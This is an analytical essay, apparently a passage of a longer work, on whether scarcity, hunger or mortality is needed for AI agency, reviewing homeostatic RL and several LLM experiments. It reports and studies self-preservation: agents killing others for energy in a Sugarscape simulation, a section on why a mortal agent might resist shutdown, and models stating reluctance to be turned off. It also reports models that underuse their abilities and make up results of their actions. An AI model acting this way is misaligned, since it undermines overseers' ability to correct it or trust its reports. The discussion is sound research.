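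*AGI Needs Hunger*, on the programme of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, makes the stronger claim that general AI won't develop real agency, self-directed learning or consciousness without "artificial hunger" for energy. Language models already carry out long tasks without needing to survive, so this claim depends largely on what counts as "real" agency. *Artificial Agency Program* makes a proposal that is easier to test, although its agents are driven mainly by curiosity instead of survival. It predicts that agents will become better at prediction and more selective in what they try to control if they cannot stop interacting with the world and if acting, remembering and learning use up their limited resources. The prediction would be wrong if tighter constraints merely made the agents' behaviour collapse.

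### Reward as the relief of a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, and a biscuit might be worth 3 points whenever the agent eats one. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead defines reward as the fulfilment of a bodily need, such as the need for food. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains that they represent the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity it regulates, such as water or temperature. The agent's drive is its distance from a set point, the state it is trying to maintain, and its reward is the reduction in that distance.

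Suppose an agent regulates only its energy, its set point is 10, and a biscuit adds 3. Its reward is the reduction in its distance from the set point. At level 4, eating a biscuit takes it to 7, so the distance falls from 6 to 3 and the reward is 3. At level 9, eating takes it to 12, so the distance rises from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1. At level 8.5, the reward is zero because eating leaves the agent 1.5 above the set point instead of 1.5 below it.

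Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward in this sense is equivalent to keeping the body stable. A short calculation shows why discounting matters to the result. Let *D*₀ be the distance at the start, *D*₁ the distance one step later, and so on, and let γ again be the discount factor. Its total reward is then

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + … = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

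The agent can't change *D*₀, so it earns the most reward by keeping all the distances after it small, especially the earliest. Without discounting, every distance except the first and last would cancel out. An agent that started at level 4, spent a thousand steps close to starvation and then ate its way up to 10 would earn 6, the same as one that ate its way up to 10 immediately.

Food has value to this agent only because of the state of its body, so the agent is more like a mouse than AIXI is. Three recent preprints (papers released before peer review) describe experiments that connect an agent's behaviour to a bodily need or a risk of running out of resources.

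### A language model on an energy budget

In *Metabolic Self-Organization*, X. Li (2026) gave the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a finite supply of energy and deducted some for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produced. The amount deducted depended on an estimate of variational free energy, roughly a measure of how surprising something is to the system. The model received feedback about its internal state along with its other input.

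With feedback, the model lasted more than 31 steps before its energy ran out, compared with about 20 without it. When Li took the feedback away, the system collapsed within 13 steps. The pattern of random disturbances mattered more than their size. The model lasted 20.5 steps on average when the disturbances drifted gradually, but only 8.6 when each was independent of the last. Li concludes that the threat of running out of energy can help produce agency, and that a "functional self-boundary" emerged without anyone designing it.

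The feedback clearly helped the model to stretch its budget, but one of Li's own results counts against the idea that running out mattered to it. The free-energy measure changed with the remaining energy at a slope of 0.0043 without feedback and only 0.0004 with it, so the model with feedback was about equally frugal whether it had plenty of energy or little. A hungry animal, by contrast, behaves differently from a full one. Steady thrift can be a good strategy, but it doesn't show that running out mattered to the model.

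### An agent that can only get weaker

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has to use language to prolong its life. Its health starts at 350 and can fall but never rise, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. In each encounter, a partner asks the agent for something, politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can refuse silently, refuse but appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and offer its help as part of an exchange. A fixed program turns its choice into words. If the partner decides to protect the agent, it takes no environmental damage in that encounter.

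That damage is 4 points for an agent in full health and rises to as much as 8 as the agent weakens, so an unprotected agent would last about 61 encounters. An appeal uses 0.25 points, and an answer with an appeal uses 1.75. If we ignore the rise in damage as the agent weakens, an appeal is better than silence if it has more than a 6 per cent chance of securing protection. Adding an answer uses another 1.5 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 37.5 percentage points. The agent has to learn these chances from experience, and its reward is the change in its expected remaining life.

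After up to 60 encounters, agents had learned which kind of answer worked for which kind of request. Agents that met partners with opposite preferences learned the opposite rule. Chen and Chen then continued the lives of 400 trained agents under three conditions:

| | Damage carries over | Health resets after each turn | Health never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent tries to increase | Expected remaining life | A separate score for gaining protection cheaply | The same separate score |
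| Does it still use the language rule it learned? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a good answer leave it healthier next turn? | Yes | No | No |
| Extra survival from using the rule, over 40 turns | About 1 turn | None | None |

The right answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in all three conditions. The agents that could not die still pursued their score, so they were goal-directed by the behavioural standard. Their choices depended slightly less on their health than the mortal agents' choices did, by about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

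Chen and Chen take the comparison to show what precariousness contributes. Some of that contribution is built into the design, since an answer can't improve an agent's health on the next turn if the experimenter resets it. The agents' scoring also differed. Only the mortal agents' goal mentioned health, so health would be expected to affect their choices more. Resetting an agent's health without changing its goal could separate the effect of mortality from the effect of the goal.

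The agent has a goal that concerns its own survival, but Chen and Chen wrote that goal and gave the agent an accurate model of its body. They say that a system whose standards arose from its own organisation would be a stronger case than theirs. They tested only one configuration, with scripted partners and a simulated body.

### Survival behaviour learned from people

The agents in the third experiment were not given a goal of surviving. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) put language models from 2024 and 2025 into a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents that compete for resources. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a food source provides 50. The agents are told that they die without energy, and that they can share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy.

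In one test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in half of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 per cent. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

In another test, the models had to fetch treasure from the north. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the instructions warned of a deadly poison zone on the way, these three complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time. Turning back doesn't by itself show that a model values survival for its own sake, because staying alive is useful for most assigned goals. An agent that wants only the treasure still has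 a reason to turn back if it expects to die before reaching it.

An added sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami see this as a sign that the original attacks may have reflected genuine survival instincts. But the energy rules were the same in both versions, so the sentence changed only how the danger was described. The percentages in this test are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials of each version. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of the six trials without the sentence and in one of the six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that wide would still appear about 8 per cent of the time.

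Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to the models' training on human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. That explanation is likely, but it makes the experiment weak evidence that the models have goals of their own. The people who wrote the training text could die. When an agent on the grid dies, the simulation stops prompting the model for that agent's moves, but the model itself is unaffected.

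### Who writes the set point?

The designer of a homeostatic agent chooses its set point. If she changed it from 10 to 0, the agent would starve itself as persistently as it had fed itself. The set point therefore looks like another assigned goal by Fulda's strict standard.

*Energentic Intelligence* (Karagöz, 2025) describes agents that exist only to persist and need no task from outside. But the simulated agent learns from a reward function that Karagöz tuned for energy and temperature. Karagöz compares it with a policy that gathers energy and never computes anything. Although that policy survives, Karagöz describes it as "effectively abandoning its purpose", which implies that the purpose includes more than survival.

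Designers can replace a set point with a more general objective, though they still have to choose that objective. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite agents that maximise the variety of their future actions and states. Death ends all variety, so these agents avoid it without any reward for surviving. They head straight for food when their energy is low and explore when it isn't.

A better reply is that animals don't choose their set points either. Evolution gave us thirst, and we still think of a thirsty person's wish for water as her own. On this reply, a goal has to fit a real need, but it doesn't matter who or what put it there. Goals and needs can differ in animals as well. A mouse on a drug that suppresses its appetite stops seeking food but still needs it. In most mice they match, because mice that didn't want what they needed left few descendants. A designer could make a machine's goals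 match its needs on purpose, but it is harder to establish whether a machine can have real needs at all.

### Does a simulated death count?

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that an AI can't keep itself running as an organism does, at least if it is a program in a data centre. An organism's matter is organised to keep the organism going, whereas an AI model is a pattern on hardware that isn't organised to preserve it. If someone cuts the power, the hardware "does not 'die'; it simply ceases to execute instructions".

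This is a strong objection to the three experiments, but it doesn't apply to every machine. Suppose a robot stores everything it has learned in memory that is erased when it loses power, with no backup. If it doesn't recharge, it permanently loses what it has learned. Even when a machine can restart, that doesn't show it had no needs. A tardigrade, a tiny animal that survives drying out, can start moving again years later, and nobody concludes that it had no needs before. It can also die permanently, just as the robot can permanently lose its memory.

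The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks that consciousness depends on biology, accepts part of this. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) quotes him conceding that physical robots could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis", although not autopoiesis. The paper's agent balances three competing needs, but only in a virtual environment.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) requires more. It discusses living neurons that researchers had wired into a machine. The neurons showed no sign of independent agency, and the paper concludes that a system's standards must come from the metabolism of the whole. Since the neurons could die, this is a reasonable warning that a mortal part doesn't give the whole machine a stake in its own survival. But one case can't show which missing ingredient would have produced agency. The neurons also lacked a body to maintain,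 which a robot could have without a metabolism.

Some researchers are moving beyond closed simulations. In *OpenLife*, Masumori (2026) reports that language-model agents in an open-world experiment earned their first outside income. Masumori does not claim to have created artificial life.

### A reason to resist being switched off

A machine with a stake in its own survival might be harder to switch off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible loss to be cautious about drastic actions. However, that caution could lead a mortal agent to resist being switched off for good, since that would itself be an irreversible loss.

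A homeostatic reward doesn't automatically have this effect. When the agent with a set point of 10 is exactly at 10, *D*₀ is 0, so by the earlier formula the most it can earn in future is 0, by staying there. If being switched off also counts as earning 0, the agent has no reason to resist, and if it expects to get hungry between meals, it has a slight reason to welcome being switched off. At level 4, it would resist, because it could still earn up to 6 by eating.

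The designer can change this by deciding how to score death. If death counts as being stuck at level 0, the contented agent loses 10 points by dying and so has a reason to avoid it. Chen and Chen's reward works in a similar way, since death reduces expected remaining life to zero. An agent with that reward would have a reason to resist a switch that it expected to end its life. Depending on the scoring, then, a machine that needs energy may or may not have a drive to avoid being switched off. But that drive is harder to leave out if the machine is meant to have goals of its own in Jonas's sense, because for Jonas the goal is continued existence.

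### Need without scarcity

Even if Jonas is right about goals, it doesn't follow that goals require scarcity. A system can need something and have more than enough of it, like the thirsty hiker beside the spring. A homeostatic agent with an unlimited supply of biscuits would still eat whenever its level fell below 8.5.

In Masumori and Ikegami's world of plenty, too, agents lost energy at every step but had plenty of food. Some GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had enough, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The agents collected energy even without scarcity, but scarcity affected how they treated each other. In the tests with no food, some models turned to killing.

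Precariousness also requires less than Scheffler's argument about mortality does, because a precarious system need never die. A rover on a part of the Moon where the Sun never sets would have to keep turning its solar panel to follow the Sun round the sky. If it stopped, the panel would face away from the light after about a week, the battery would go flat and the rover's memory would be erased. The rover never runs short of sunlight and could keep going for ever. Even with unlimited processing, it would still have to turn the panel. Only its battery must be finite, because with an endless store of energy it could stop turning the panel and lose nothing.

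## Language models given more computation

Researchers cannot give a machine unlimited computation, but they can give it more and see whether it pursues its goals differently. Language models suit this test because developers train the same design in several sizes and often let users set how long a model reasons. If limited computation were the source of a system's priorities, we might expect those priorities to weaken as the limit rises.

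There are three ways to give a language model more computation. A larger model has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it does more arithmetic for each word and can store more of what it learned. A model that reasons for longer writes more tokens before it answers. An agent with a larger budget can take more steps and use tools, such as web search, more often. Longer reasoning adds only computation, but a larger model also has more memory, and a web search brings in new information that no amount of computation could replace.

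### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

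They then looked for a single ranking that fits all these probabilities. Their statistical model gives each outcome *x* a utility that varies from one answer to the next, with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose tea, coffee and water have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The language model should then choose tea over coffee 84 per cent of the time, coffee over water 84 per cent, and tea over water 98 per cent. Its answers vary, but they fit one ranking.

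The ranking fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed preference cycles, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each pair. But 500 outcomes make 20.7 million triples, so a rate just under 1 per cent would still allow about 200,000 cycles, and a single cycle is enough for a money pump.

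Some of this improvement may come from understanding the question better. A small model that always answers "A" appears to have no preference once the researchers swap the order of the options, and such answers easily produce cycles. A larger model that takes both options into account would have fewer cycles even if its preferences about the outcomes were no stronger.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Their rankings therefore have some connection to their answers about hypothetical choices.

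No dealer was exploiting these models, and they had no money to lose, so they can't have become more consistent through inconsistent models going broke. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' rankings also resemble each other because their training data overlaps. Someone who thinks coherence depends on scarcity could reply that the people who wrote the training data had limited time and money. The experiment can't rule out that the models' consistency came from those limits, but it shows that a system's preferences can become more consistent without the system itself facing ruin.

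A model with fewer cycles in its preferences could still keep putting off a task it plans to do. When Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later, hyperbolic discounting closely fitted its choices, and it fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In a simulation by Lamont and colleagues, an agent that discounted this way kept planning to start its task at the next step.

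### Does longer reasoning make errors less consistent?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of consistency. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

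For programming tasks, they scored each test 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed. The table applies their formula to three imaginary agents whose code is run on ten tests.

| Agent | Average failures out of 10 | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test one time in five | 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
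| Fails each test one time in twenty | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

The agent in the bottom row has the highest error-incoherence, although it makes the fewest mistakes and its results vary less than those of the agent above it. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an agent behaves erratically most of the time. An agent can also have a high score while pursuing a goal, like an archer who aims at the bull's-eye but scatters arrows around it.

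Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, so they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but a larger share of their error came from inconsistency.

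On the science questions, a larger reasoning budget made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This is compatible with longer attempts being less consistent, because an attempt may run long when the model has gone wrong, whereas a larger budget only allows more reasoning. The researchers did not establish why longer attempts are less consistent. They think a larger budget probably helps models to backtrack and correct themselves.

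Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned where to go sooner than how to get there reliably.

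These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked whether answers to different questions fit one ranking. Hägele and colleagues asked whether repeated answers to one question agree. The choices between tea, coffee and water could fit one ranking perfectly while 16 per cent of the answers about tea and coffee went against it. Mazeika and colleagues also combined repeated answers before checking for cycles, which averages out much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. Bias also exists only if a question has a right answer, and questions about preferences, such as a preference for parrots, don't have one.

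Extra computation can remove this variation directly. On the science questions, Hägele and colleagues averaged *E* answers from o4-mini, which divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 80 to 20 per cent. With infinitely many answers, only the bias would remain, so the average would always be the same, right or wrong. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't undo a whole course of action and try again. It could still average several answers before each step.

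### When more thinking makes answers worse

More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to find cases of this. In one, a model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given irrelevant statements about probability, and asked to count the fruit. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

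In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy, so the results show that extra reasoning can do harm, not that it usually does.

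When an agent does worse with more time, it is using the extra time badly, because it could have stopped early and given the answer it already had. The number of fruit and the instruction to report it are the same however long Opus 4 reasons. A tight budget limits its tendency to use every statement in the prompt, much as commitment kept the Tileworld agents from chasing the nearest hole. This result therefore doesn't show that agency needs limits, though someone who holds that view could take it as evidence that scarcity keeps an agent focused on its goal.

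Longer reasoning sometimes changes a model's stated attitude as well as its accuracy. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being turned off. As reasoning increased, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. Sonnet 4's answers often included doubts about whether its stated reluctance was real. Since the three models responded differently to extra reasoning, computation alone doesn't explain the change. The question also didn't put any model in danger of being turned off.

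### Abilities that go unused

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. Their measure is

*GD* = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R** − *R*₀),

where *R* is the agent's average score, *R*₀ is the score for acting at random, and *R** is the score it would get if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices build a tower 15 cm high on average, the agent's towers average 16.5 cm and its abilities would allow 17 cm, then *GD* is 0.75. A weak agent that does its best scores 1.

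The researchers estimated *R** by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings had a typical error of 10 per cent. Suppose two blocks are 9 cm and 8.5 cm high. With one reading each, the shorter block will seem taller about 34 per cent of the time. With nine readings each, that falls to about 11 per cent.

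When a model's whole task was to estimate a block's height, it took several readings. Every model took fewer when the estimate was one step in building a tower, and most then built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro stated in its output that it should probably take more readings, but still measured each block only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

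The models limited their measuring even though the task neither restricted nor penalised it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which could compete with the goal in the prompt. If so, limits imposed during training can affect how a model pursues a goal even when those limits no longer apply. The tests date from March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the results of their own actions.

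*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests the behavioural standard more closely. The agent kept pursuing its goal when researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder, and it could handle goals that required an intermediate step. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals influenced its behaviour. The agent therefore has some of the persistence and plasticity that Fulda describes, though less than a cheetah that ignores everything except the gazelle.

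### Telling an agent what it has left

A larger budget helps only if an agent uses it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited how many searches and page visits an agent could make when answering hard questions. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its limit was 30 or 100. The researchers then added a tracker that showed the remaining budget after every tool call.

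| Limit on each tool | Tracker | Correct answers | Searches per question | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 |

An agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 did as well as one with no tracker and a limit of 100. On 500 programming tasks with a limit of 50 tool calls, a tracker raised the share that Gemini 3 Flash solved from 36.8 to 55.4 per cent.

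This is weaker evidence that scarcity leads to priorities than it looks, because the researchers supplied the priorities along with the budget. The tracker came with instructions for the search agent to explore broadly, with three to five queries at a time, while at least 70 per cent of the budget remained, and to send one focused query when less than 30 per cent remained. To find out what the budget does by itself, the researchers would have to show the agent the tracker's numbers without the instructions.

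In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents adjust to a stated budget. A local search used 18 units, a web search 70 and "deep research" 260. Agents failed a task if they exceeded the budget. On 115 tasks, the answer was available only through deep research, and reaching it took about 322 units in total. GPT-5.4 used deep research on none of these tasks with a budget of 202 units, on one with 370, and on three with 644. It usually called no tools.

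Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on 72 tasks that a search using little of the budget could solve. As its budget grew from 90 to 480 units, the number of these tasks on which it used deep research rose from one to 14. Wu and colleagues sum up the problem as "Budget compliance is not budget conditioning", meaning that an agent can stay within a budget without using it to decide what to do.

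According to the argument from scarcity, limited means lead an agent to set priorities, but GPT-5.4 shows that they don't always do so. A budget gives an agent a reason to set priorities, but the agent also has to recognise that reason and act on it. The budget did limit success at the assigned goal, though a defender of the argument might object that a number in a prompt isn't real scarcity because the model loses nothing by exceeding it. But scarcity doesn't require a threat to the agent, since Robbins's man dividing his day between work and rest doesn't need to be in danger.

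Agents that are better at tasks also do not seem to be much more aware of their limits. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict repeatedly how much more of their budget they would need, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35. They found that training can improve this awareness, so agents may learn it separately from the task.

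### Tasks that take people many hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers timed human experts on the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve can be written as

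*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour ones. The hours describe how long people take, and the model may finish much sooner.

The 2025 paper put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put that of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original measurements used only software engineering or research tasks, and that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task.

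Even with those limits, the measurements are strong evidence that a system can pursue a goal through a long task without its existence being at risk. It doesn't need an energy budget like the one Li imposed on Qwen. Failing one of METR's tasks doesn't threaten a model's existence or affect its next attempt. The 2025 paper attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which is much of what the behavioural standard requires.

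The goals are still assigned, so success at these tasks doesn't meet the stricter standard. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found are a harder case because no designer wrote them down. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But a preference that nobody intended isn't necessarily the model's own. On Fulda's account, it is the model's own only if it arises from what the model needs or values. The models' open-ended answers give some evidence that they have values, but answers about a hypothetical museum fire are a weak test of whether those values guide action.

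### From more computation to unlimited computation

All these models were finite. The longest reasoning budget that Gema and colleagues gave Sonnet 4 was 16,384 tokens, or roughly 13,000 words. A trend up to that point may not continue, and extending different trends can lead to opposite conclusions. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose in longer attempts, and if that rise continued, an endless attempt would make only inconsistent errors. But averaging more answers reduced inconsistent errors, and none would remain if that effect continued without limit.

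Even a perfectly regular trend wouldn't show what happens when computation is unlimited. An experimenter who gave Hutter's lazy agents lifetimes of ten, a thousand and a million steps would see them all eventually act, and would have no reason to expect that an agent with an infinite lifetime never does. To learn about unlimited computation, we have to reason from a definition, as Hutter did with AIXI.

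Training adds a further difficulty, because a model learns under limits before anyone loosens them. If developers reward short answers, the model may keep using few tokens even when it has plenty. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalising only one for long answers, and then giving both the same high token limit. If only the penalised copy ranked its options and dropped the less useful ones, that would be good evidence that scarcity during training produces priorities. If both did, something else would have to explain the priorities, such as the human writing they learned from or the limits that both copies still had.
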